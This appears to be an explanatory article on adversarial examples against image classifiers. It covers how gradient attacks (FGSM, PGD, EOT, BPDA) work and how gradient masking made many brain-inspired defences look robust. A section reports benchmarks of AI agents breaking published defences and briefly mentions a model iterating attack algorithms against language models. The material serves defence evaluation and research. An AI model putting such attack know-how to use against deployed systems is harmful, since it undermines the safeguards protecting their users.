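# Brain-inspired and knowledge-informed defences against adversarial examples in deep networks

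## Adversarial examples and how a defence is tested

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel colours of a photograph by amounts that a person would not notice, and a deep network that had labelled the photograph correctly now gives a wrong label, often with high confidence. Researchers described the effect in deep networks in 2013 and have proposed defences ever since. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

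Two families of defence start from the differences between deep networks and people. One copies features of the brain, for instance by giving a network a first layer modelled on the visual cortex. The other supplies structured knowledge about the world, such as which parts an object has or which labels exclude each other. A high score against a standard attack is weak evidence that either kind of defence works until someone has attacked it with full knowledge of its design.

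### The attack as an optimisation problem

A classifier takes an image $x$ and returns a probability for each class. Its loss $L(x, y)$ is a number that is large when the classifier gives the true class $y$ a low probability. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x + \delta,\, y)$$

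Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make under a chosen measure of size. Most work uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the biggest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value in the image move by up to 8 steps out of 255. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squares of the changes, an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. The difference matters on datasets with many similar classes, where an untargeted attack can succeed by making the network mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman, an error with little security consequence.

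A linear classifier shows why tiny changes to an image can be enough to change its label. Suppose the classifier has 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1, and a weight of +1 or −1 on each. It adds up the weighted inputs and labels the image "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. An attacker takes an image that scores +5 and changes every input by 0.01, downwards where the weight is +1 and upwards where it is −1. Each change lowers the total by only 0.01, but together they lower it by 10, so the image scores −5 and is labelled "dog". Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 0.3$.

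In general, the worst perturbation changes the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. This change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas the effect of random noise grows only with the square root of that number. A typical colour image for a modern network has 224 × 224 × 3 values, about 150,000, so an attacker can change the score far more than in the example. Because the two effects grow at different rates, a network can withstand noise, blur and other common corruptions and still fail completely against an attacker.

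Many deep networks, though nonlinear, behave almost linearly over very short distances. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which measures how much the loss would change for a small change in each pixel, then takes the place of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, applies the linear attack directly. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction of the gradient's sign.

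$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

One big step overshoots if the loss surface bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps, and recomputes the gradient at each one. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj clips any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, ran between 100 and 10,000 such steps per attack, as many as it took for the loss to stop rising.

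Both methods need the gradient, and therefore the network's architecture and weights. Attacks that use this information are called white-box attacks. A black-box attacker can only send images to the model and observe its outputs, or train a substitute model and attack that instead. Attacks that fool the substitute often fool the original model too. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack after the defence is fixed, with full knowledge of how the defence works. Adaptive attacks are the most important test, because a defence that works only against attackers who don't know about it will stop working once it is published.

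### Adversarial training

The obvious response is to train the network on the attacks. Adversarial training turns the search for weights $\theta$ into a game with two layers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

In practice, for each batch of images the training program runs PGD against the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the resulting images correctly. Old adversarial examples become less effective as the weights change, so the program has to keep making new ones, which takes a lot of computation. The method is also the baseline that any other defence has to beat.

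RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks the best results. It uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to measure robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a model still classifies correctly. Its main track uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small colour images in ten classes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and its usual budget is half that for CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures here come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which collected the leaderboard's entries.

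| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial training with PGD, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best entry (2024) | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 74% in six years, and much of that gain came from scale. The best entry is a very wide network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest model dated from 2024. The best model still misclassifies more than a quarter of these small images when they are attacked, even though it has only ten classes to choose from and most people would not notice the changes to the images.

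Bunzel also found that clean accuracy across the 30 ImageNet models was on average 8.5 points lower than the same architecture reaches with ordinary training. Athalye and colleagues point out that training a network against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations gives it only limited protection against perturbations of other shapes. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe progress as slow even on this "toy" problem of small perturbations, and partly blame evaluations that were not rigorous.

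### Gradient masking

Evaluations most often go wrong because of gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, a network might first round each colour value to one of 16 levels. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its derivative is zero there, and so is the gradient of the whole model. PGD computes a zero gradient and stays where it started, and the defender reports high robust accuracy. But the rest of the network is as fragile as before, and a perturbation that moves enough values to a different level will still fool it.

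Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that a defence's design makes unavoidable, and they found three sources. A step without a proper derivative, like the rounding above, shatters the gradient. Randomness at test time changes the gradient from one run to the next. Very long chains of computation, as when a defence feeds an image through an optimisation loop before classifying it, make the gradient vanish or explode. Designers often did not realise that their defence worked this way.

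The paper also lists symptoms, each of which is something that could not happen if the attack were working properly:

- FGSM does better than PGD. Many small steps should find at least as good an answer as one large one, so PGD has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones, although the white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images. With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture entirely, and accuracy should fall to zero.
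- Random sampling within the budget (100,000 tries, say) turns up adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget brings little or no extra success.

These checks are easy to run and worth looking for in any paper that proposes a defence. Passing them does not rule out masking, which can occur without any of the symptoms.

### What the attacker does about it

For randomness the remedy is averaging. Suppose a defence adds random noise to the image or randomly resizes it before classification. The gradient from one run points partly in a direction that only helps against that particular draw of noise. The attacker instead wants an image that fools the model on average, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

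$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(x, y; r)\big] \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x, y; r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x L(x, y; r_n)}{n}$$

Here $L(x, y; r)$ is the loss on a run in which the defence's randomness comes out as $r$, and $r_1$ to $r_n$ are separate draws. At every step of PGD, the attacker runs the model $n$ times, averages the gradients, and uses the average to update the input. This is called expectation over transformation (EOT). It multiplies the computation the attack needs by $n$, but too small an $n$ leaves the update direction noisy, so the number of draws is one of the first things to check when a randomised defence is tested.

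Where a step in the model has no useful gradient, the attacker substitutes a smooth function for it. This is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In the rounding example, the attacker runs the real model forwards, rounding included, and then computes the gradient as though rounding had returned its input unchanged. That is slightly wrong, but rounding does return something close to its input, so over many steps the errors wash out. For a step that changes its input more drastically the attacker finds some differentiable function that approximates it, training a small network for the purpose if need be. The substitution belongs on the backward pass only. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth stand-in in both directions, the attack became much weaker and in one case failed altogether. (For defences with long optimisation loops they used a third trick, a change of variables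 that lets the attacker search only among images which the loop would leave alone.)

An attacker can also avoid using gradients. Score-based attacks try out changes and keep those that lower the probability of the true class, while decision-based attacks use only the final label. Both need many more queries than gradient-based attacks, but a staircase function does not stop them. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) found that these "black-box" methods sometimes worked better even when the attacker had the model's weights, because the loss was too jagged for gradients to help. Another option is to compute gradients on a similar model that has no masking and use them to attack the defended model.

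### AutoAttack and its limits

By 2020 the field needed a test that did not depend on how hard defenders tried to break their own work, and AutoAttack became that test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. One is untargeted and uses the ordinary training loss. The other is targeted and uses a loss that compares the gaps between class scores, which keeps the gradient usable when the network is extremely confident. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and searches at random by changing square patches of the image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

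Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking can still inflate the result. RobustBench therefore also lists the best known robust accuracy, which includes stronger attacks where somebody has run them. MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. It scores 73.10% once Auto-PGD uses gradient substitution, slightly below the 73.71% that the underlying adversarially trained network scores without the add-on. Another defence, which appends a block based on differential equations to an existing network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers transferred perturbations from that network, below the 66.56% that the network scores by itself.

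This casts some doubt on the ImageNet figure in the table, because that model also uses MeanSparse and its 62.12% is a plain AutoAttack score. The score is probably overstated by a few percentage points at most, because an adversarially trained network of the same type without MeanSparse reaches 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*).

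Randomised models are a worse problem for AutoAttack. The standard version computes each gradient from a single run of the network, so every step is partly noise. Auto-PGD also shortens its steps when the loss stops rising, and Square Attack keeps or discards a patch by comparing two scores. If the same image gives different scores on two runs, both tests will often give the wrong result, and the model looks more robust than it is. A separate version of AutoAttack for randomised models averages the gradients over repeated runs. Several brain-inspired defences rely on noise or random sampling, so it matters a good deal which version produced their published results.

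### Two rounds of broken defences

The remedies come largely from one case study. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Within the defenders' own budgets, accuracy fell to 5% or less for five of the seven, to 9% for one, and to 55% for one tested on handwritten digits. The other two defences, which did not mask gradients, were both forms of adversarial training. One of them, PGD-based adversarial training, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its defenders had already run all the checks for masking.

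Almost no defence papers tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. Even so, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the recent defences they picked from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Most of the defences ended up no more robust than an undefended baseline. The attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than those the defenders had tried on their own defences.

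The mistakes were mostly in method. Many defenders had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without working out what attack their own required. Some had maximised a loss that was a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser would have returned images the model classified correctly. Complicated defences often depended on one or two components, and attacking those was enough to break them. Many defences that combined a new idea with adversarial training were also less robust than adversarial training alone. This matters for nearly every case below, because such combinations are so common. If the added component masks gradients, the attack used during training fails to find real adversarial examples, and the network learns to resist only weak attacks.

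A single successful attack is enough to show that a defence fails, whereas its designers have to argue that no attack can succeed. Without a proof, a measured robust accuracy is therefore always an upper bound on the true value, however careful the testing, and how tight the bound is depends on who has tried to break the defence.

### Can a machine do the attacking?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded from the variety of their thirteen attacks that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the defence at hand. This still holds in one sense, because the corrected scores on RobustBench show that a fixed set of attacks misses some weaknesses. But the search for adversarial examples was always automatic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which is mainly about language models, notes that simple algorithms such as PGD, which need little compute, break these defences far more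 effectively than any person could by hand. People read the defence, worked out why the gradient was useless, and wrote a loss that gave a useful one. Language-model agents can now do some of that work.

Carlini and colleagues built a benchmark to measure how well an AI agent can break defences. It contains 51 implementations of published defences, taken from the original researchers' code or from reimplementations by others, and 24 tidied-up versions from a self-study course. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images and must return perturbed images within the perturbation budget. A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half its clean accuracy. The agent works in the order a human expert would: get the model to run, make it differentiable, check with FGSM that the gradient is useful for an attack, then extend the attack to PGD.

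In the final version of the benchmark, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at ICML, an ensemble of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real defences. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke nearly as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

Messy code contributed heavily to the failures in an earlier round of tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could get only 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and only 22 to yield a gradient, and no model broke any of the 16 that used an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. Obfuscated gradients were another obstacle. When a gradient existed but did not point in a useful direction, the agent never found the fix, a task that the 2020 paper had said needs a person.

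All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so 37% is best treated as a lower bound. In 2026 researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of existing algorithms for attacking language models, their results and a computing cluster, and had it write and revise the algorithms in a loop. This is closer to research than to following a known procedure. The old claim therefore looks wrong as a general statement, but an agent's failure to break a defence shouldn't count as evidence that the defence is sound. A success on the benchmark isn't always conclusive either, because Carlini and colleagues sometimes ran simplified versions of a defence or used settings that its designers might dispute.

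### Why look to people

Despite this history, there is an argument for expecting a cleverer design to do better than adversarial training: human vision is already robust. The perturbations that fool a network leave the picture looking unchanged to a person, so human vision must do something that these networks do not, and copying the right feature of the brain might make a network robust too.

Adversarial training does not make a network classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures to which two of the networks confidently gave different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each network matched the human choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other people predicted them 85% to 87% of the time. The design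 forces part of this result, because two networks that always disagree must average 50% agreement with people choosing between their labels. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

Adversarial training makes a network's answers stable near its training images but does not give it human categories. Brain-inspired designs could fill that gap, but it remains unclear which feature of the brain to copy, since a feature could easily matter for human vision and give no protection against PGD.

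The other argument is that explicit knowledge can expose a classifier's mistakes. A driver will not mistake a red octagon marked STOP for a speed limit sign, because speed limit signs are not octagons and have numbers on them. An ordinary classifier maps pixels to a label without checking the label against such facts. If designers state the facts in advance and add auxiliary models that recognise shape and text, a wrong label should contradict those models' outputs, and the system can correct it or at least refuse to answer. But the auxiliary models are usually neural networks too, and an attacker who knows about the check will include them in the loss and attack all the models at once. The knowledge therefore helps only to the extent that fooling all the models within one perturbation budget is harder than fooling the classifier alone.

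## Networks with saturated neurons and with sparse activity

A linear classifier is easy to attack because it adds up thousands of small changes to its input. Neurons in the brain probably do not add on this scale, and several defences are based on that difference. Some push artificial neurons to the ends of their range, where a small change in the input barely changes the output. Others keep most neurons in a layer silent, as the visual cortex does, so an attacker has fewer to influence. Both kinds of network did well against standard attacks, but much of the gain disappeared once researchers worked out why those attacks were failing.

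### The argument from dendrites

A neuron receives its inputs on dendrites, branching fibres that carry voltage signals towards the cell body. Dendrites contain many voltage-sensitive ion channels, which make each branch behave more like a switch than a passive cable that adds up its signals. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, estimate that roughly 10 to 100 inputs can add linearly. Many branches are either far below or far above their threshold, so a small disturbance tends not to pass through them.

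They did not model dendrites. They took ordinary networks and trained them so that the neurons saturate. An artificial neuron computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and passes it through an activation function $\phi$. The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, climbs from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is flat on the negative side only. To push neurons into the flat parts, Nayebi and Ganguli added a penalty to the training loss:

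$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \phi_c(h_i^l), \qquad \phi_c(z) = \inf_{z' \in S} |z - z'|, \qquad S = \{z : \phi'(z) = 0\}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the weighted sum entering neuron $i$ of layer $l$, and $S$ is the set of values where the activation function is flat. The penalty adds up each neuron's distance from the nearest flat region over the whole network. The constant $\lambda$ sets its strength, and they had to raise it gradually from zero during training. For a ReLU, the distance is $\max(0, z)$. A sigmoid is never perfectly flat, so they used its slope, $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, instead. Training the sigmoid network therefore shrinks the same slopes that a gradient attack has to multiply together.

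They tested the networks with FGSM on MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale handwritten digits. The budget was 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This is far more than 8/255, but usual for such simple images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Saturation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6% / 0% | 92.27% / 81.71% | 97.01% / 94.43% |
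| ReLU | 98.1% / 0.41% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 95.24% / 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 99.35% / 5.62% | 99.32% / 83.83% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

The saturated convolutional network lost less than one point under attack, although it was not trained on adversarial examples. The adversarial training baseline in the table is weak because it is the early version, which uses one-step FGSM examples instead of PGD.

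Nayebi and Ganguli also tried stronger attacks. They used gradient descent to alter an image of one digit so that the network would label it as another digit of their choice, with no limit on the size of the change. This usually worked on an ordinary network within 10 steps. In some cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, the saturated sigmoid network still classified the image correctly after 30 million steps. A second-order method, which also estimates how the loss surface curves, failed on most digit pairs after 1,000 steps.

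To explain this geometrically, they moved in a straight line through pixel space from an image of one digit to an image of another and measured how quickly the output probabilities changed. In the ordinary network the probabilities shifted smoothly, while in the saturated one they stayed flat for long stretches and then jumped. The same experiment gives reason to doubt that this flatness is robustness. The straight line does lead from a 3 to a 7, so if a gradient attack with no budget limit fails to get there in 30 million steps, it is most likely because its gradients are useless.

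### Gradients that round to zero

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, trained their own three-layer networks with the saturation penalty and reproduced the effect. The sigmoid version scored 97.2% on clean images and 96.6% under FGSM. However, more than 98% of the elements of the gradient FGSM used were exactly zero, compared with none in an ordinary network, and the others were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than normal. For 97.9% of the images the entire gradient was zero, so FGSM, which perturbs an image using the sign of the gradient, returned those images unchanged.

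The zeros come from rounding. A sigmoid neuron with a weighted input of 40 has output $\sigma = 1/(1+e^{-40})$, which is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ less than 1. A computer that keeps 16 significant digits stores this as exactly 1, so it calculates the slope, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, as 0 instead of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. Deep-learning software usually keeps only about seven digits, so the same thing happens at any input above about 17. Even exact slopes would not help much, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of successive layers. The product of three such slopes is about $10^{-52}$, which is too small for seven-digit arithmetic to represent.

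Now divide the input by ten. At 4 the sigmoid returns 0.982, so the neuron is still almost fully on and passes nearly the same signal to the next layer. But its slope is now about 0.018, some four thousand million million times larger, and the computer has no difficulty with it. (Scaling the input down also multiplies the gradient by a tenth at each layer, but FGSM uses only the signs, so a common factor makes no difference.)

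Brendel and Bethge attacked the sigmoid network by lowering the gain, the factor that multiplies each sigmoid's input, while they computed the gradient. They used that gradient for a single FGSM step and gave the resulting image to the original network at full gain. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. The ReLU network saturated in the final operation, which turns class scores into probabilities, so they scaled down the scores there, and a single FGSM step reduced accuracy from 98.0% to 8.4%.

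Brendel and Bethge did not have the original source code, so they attacked a reimplementation and could not rule out differences in the settings. They also reported results only for fully connected networks, not for the convolutional network with the headline figure of 98.45%. They concluded that nobody had yet shown the robustness to be more than a numerical limitation. If anything, that seems too cautious, given how closely their networks matched the original ones before the attack and how completely they failed after it.

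A saturated neuron gives little protection because an attacker can move its input far enough to reach the sigmoid's steep part around 0. The saturated networks had a wider range of weights than ordinary ones, with long tails of extreme values, and larger weights both saturate a neuron and make it easier to move out of saturation. Suppose a first-layer neuron has a weighted sum of 40 and 784 inputs, one for each MNIST pixel, with an average absolute weight of 0.5. Changing every pixel by 0.25 in the right direction moves the sum by 784 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 98. If half of the pixels cannot move the right way because they are already black or white, the attacker can still move the sum by 49, from 40 to −9, which switches the neuron off.

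### Only the strongest neurons stay active

In the brain, active neurons suppress their neighbours, so that only a small share respond to any one image. The k-winners-take-all layer (k-WTA) is a simple version of this competition, and related models go back to the 1980s. It keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest elements of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

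Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced the ReLUs in standard image classifiers with this function and changed nothing else. The share of neurons that stay active, $\gamma$, was 10% or 20% in their main tests.

The function was chosen because it is discontinuous. Suppose one active place is left for two neurons, whose outputs are 5.001 and 5.000. A neuron in the next layer gives the first a weight of +2 and the second a weight of −2. The first neuron has the larger output, so it is active and contributes about +10. If a tiny perturbation raises the second neuron's output to 5.002, the second replaces the first and the contribution jumps to about −10. With ReLUs, both neurons would have been active throughout and the sum would have changed by 0.004. The gradient computed before the switch does not reflect the jump, because the second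 neuron was off and its derivative was zero.

Xiao and colleagues proved that such switches are everywhere if the layer is wide. They considered a layer with random weights and $m$ inputs, and let $\beta$ be a minimum difference between the directions of two inputs (measured as a squared distance relative to the input's length). Once the width reaches the order of $\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}\log\frac{m}{\gamma\beta}$, then with probability at least $1 - 2^{-m}$, any input that differs from the original by at least $\beta$ activates a different set of neurons. A wider layer therefore divides the space of images into finer pieces, each with its own unrelated gradient. They argued that training still works because different training images activate almost separate sets of neurons in a wide network, and small weight changes rarely alter those sets.

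They wanted a network whose adversarial examples are "evasive rather than eliminated", since others had argued that adversarial examples might be unavoidable. They knew that attackers had beaten earlier defences of this type by replacing the non-smooth step with a smooth substitute. They expected this attack to fail on their network because it would need a substitute for every layer, and the errors would accumulate.

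Their k-WTA network with ordinary training kept 13.1% accuracy in the worst case across five kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, while the ReLU network kept none. With adversarial training, the k-WTA network kept 50.7% and the ReLU network 43.6%. They also found that black-box attacks did no better than white-box ones, so one of the usual symptoms of masking was absent. But all the black-box attacks they tried transferred perturbations from another network, and such attacks are often weak. Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights can differ greatly in their internal workings.

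Tramèr and colleagues first ran ordinary PGD for 400 steps instead of 20 to 40. The loss jumped up and down instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. So they plotted the network's output along a random direction from a clean image. The output formed a series of plateaus with sudden jumps between them, all within a 0.1% change to the image. The gradient gives only the slope of the plateau the image is on, so it is useless a fraction of a step away.

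Instead of using a smooth substitute for the k-WTA function, the attack estimated the average gradient over a neighbourhood of the image. It used 20,000 random perturbations per step, with a standard deviation of 8/255, about as wide as the perturbation budget. Attackers use the same averaging against randomised defences, although this network has no randomness. The averaging largely cancels the jumps and leaves the broad slope of the loss landscape. A hundred steps take about two million evaluations per image, which is a lot of computation but feasible for a test. Accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% (the figure in the later conference version) to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

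The second result is more damaging, because the same kind of network with plain ReLUs and adversarial training kept over 40% accuracy. The k-WTA layers had therefore removed nearly all of the protection adversarial training normally gives. The masking had also weakened the PGD attack used in training.

### A sparse and noisy encoder

In a k-WTA network, sparsity mainly hides the gradient. Sparsity could also be used to remove the perturbation before it reaches the classifier, and *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) presents a front end designed to do this. Its design combines several features of biological vision: many more feature detectors than inputs, competition between the detectors, random synapse failures, and an all-or-nothing response.

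The encoder cuts a CIFAR-10 image into overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels, so each patch has 48 colour values. It compares each patch with a dictionary of 500 small patterns learned from unlabelled images, which gives 500 coefficients. Then it discards almost all of this information:

1. It keeps the 50 coefficients with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero.
2. It drops each of the 50 at random with a probability of 95%, which leaves two or three on average.
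3. It sets any coefficient below a threshold to zero and keeps only the sign of the rest, scaled by a fixed number for each pattern.

Each coefficient is linear in the pixel values, with the pattern $d$ as the weights, so an attacker can change it by at most $\varepsilon \|d\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute weights. Bakiskan and colleagues set the threshold at three times this maximum. An attacker therefore cannot turn a surviving positive coefficient into a surviving negative one, which would take a change of at least six times the maximum. The attacker can still switch a coefficient on or off if it starts within $\varepsilon \|d\|_1$ of the threshold, or change which 50 coefficients pass the first selection step.

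A decoder network then turns the codes back into something the size of an image, and an ordinary classifier labels it. The decoder and classifier were trained together on clean images only, and the output was averaged over ten random runs of the encoder.

They first attacked their own design with a white-box attack that averaged gradients over 40 random runs and replaced the thresholding step with a smooth function. Accuracy fell from 80.06% to 61.28% at 8/255, a result that would have beaten PGD-based adversarial training by a wide margin. For an indirect attack, they then trained a second decoder to reconstruct the original image, which the real decoder does not do, and put a classifier behind it. Because the reconstruction resembled the original image, they could compute gradients as if the whole front end returned the image unchanged. Perturbations computed on this substitute model reduced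 the real model's accuracy to 39.53%. Three adversarially trained networks of the same type kept between 42% and 46%.

They also removed one component at a time, retrained the system and repeated both attacks.

| Version of the defence | Clean | White-box attack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80.06% | 61.28% | 39.53% |
| Without thresholding and signs | 81.68% | 38.48% | 37.95% |
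| Without random dropping | 76.93% | 76.61% | 34.68% |
| Without the top-50 selection | 65.72% | 23.35% | 29.95% |

Bakiskan and colleagues conclude from these figures that every component contributes to robustness. This is true if one takes the lower of the two attack scores in each row, but the contributions are very unequal. Thresholding adds 23 points against the white-box attack and less than two against the transfer attack, so nearly all of its apparent benefit was gradient masking. Without random dropping, the white-box attack barely lowers accuracy (76.61%, against 76.93% on clean images), yet this version is weaker than the complete one under transfer. Competition between coefficients seems to contribute most of the real robustness, since removing it lowers robust accuracy by 16 points, though it also lowers clean accuracy by 14 points.

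The remaining accuracy is still higher than most defences of this type achieve. Without any adversarial training, the network kept nearly 40% accuracy under a budget that reduces an undefended network to 0%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger pictures, it kept 65.45% at 8/255, compared with 53.32% and 59.46% for two adversarially trained networks. But those two networks had fewer than 10,000 images to learn from, which handicaps them. The encoder's figures also depend on the strength of its designers' attacks, which all relied on gradients and used 20 steps and a single start. The robustness measured with the first attack was more than 20 points too high, and a stronger attack than the second may exist.

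### Defences that met only standard attacks

Other brain-inspired models have not had to face that sort of scrutiny. The most detailed comes from Kim, Rego and colleagues, in *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* (2020). It starts with a simulated retina, whose cell types respond to light and dark and inhibit one another, and which converts the picture into pulses. The model adds up the pulses over 128 milliseconds and uses the totals to reweight the original image. A model of the visual cortex then performs sparse coding, which means finding a short list of patterns that together reproduce the image:

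$$\min_{a} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - \Phi a\|_2^2 + \lambda \|a\|_1$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the patterns, and $a$ contains the strength of each one. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many patterns. The solver simulates a population of neurons, each of which charges up according to how well its pattern matches the input. Once a neuron passes a threshold, it suppresses others with similar patterns. Small perturbations that no pattern can represent should drop out of the reconstruction.

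Kim and colleagues used PGD to attack an ordinary ResNet50 image classifier on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, which lowered its accuracy from 56.0% to 9.5%. Passing the attacked pictures through their model before classifying them raised accuracy to 35.4%, or 35.7% with feedback from higher to lower layers. On clean pictures, the model lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 percentage points.

The perturbations in this experiment were designed for the bare ResNet50, without taking the defence into account, and almost any image processing disturbs them. On the same pictures, heavy JPEG compression brought accuracy back to 23.5%, and a smoothing method called total variation minimisation brought it back to 25.3%, although attackers had already broken a defence based on that method in 2018. The biological model filters out these particular perturbations better than the other methods do, but it is not known whether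 it resists an attacker who knows about it. The claim that its output is "inherently immune to adversarial examples" goes well beyond the evidence, though the paper also says that the model is not meant as a comprehensive new defence.

In *Denoised Internal Models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a wider range of attacks on the defence itself. Their model first removes noise from the image, a step they compare to the work of the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. It then passes the image to ten autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, one for each MNIST digit. Each autoencoder learns to reproduce its own digit and to return a black image for any other, imitating brain cells that respond to a single concept. The model chooses the digit whose autoencoder produces the brightest output.

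They ran 42 attacks from a standard library, but many of these are just random noise, blur or changes of contrast, and an undefended network kept at least 98% accuracy against 13 of them. Two of the serious attacks gave very different results at a budget of 0.3. The model kept 85% accuracy under PGD, which made it look about nine times as robust as it was, but only 9% under an attack that starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary between right and wrong answers back towards the original. The same Brendel and Bethge helped design this second attack.

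A second version rounds every pixel to black or white, both before and after removing the noise, and kept 78% accuracy against all the attacks with this type of budget combined. But an ordinary convolutional network with rounded inputs kept 69%, so most of the protection comes from the rounding rather than the brain-inspired design. MNIST digits are already nearly black and white, and rounding erases a change of 0.3 to a pixel close to 0 or 1. This robustness is real, but it doesn't carry over to photographs, where most pixels have intermediate values.

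Some new work still tests defences to the older standard. In *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations*, Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) trained networks with a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the neurons at both ends are active together. In the version they attacked, all weights were zero or positive, in keeping with Dale's law (a neuron either excites all its targets or inhibits them all). About 90% of the weights ended up at zero, and the rest followed a skewed distribution like that of real synapses. Under 40-step PGD, the network's accuracy was stable up to a budget of 0.1 and then declined steadily, while a conventionally trained network lost accuracy sharply.

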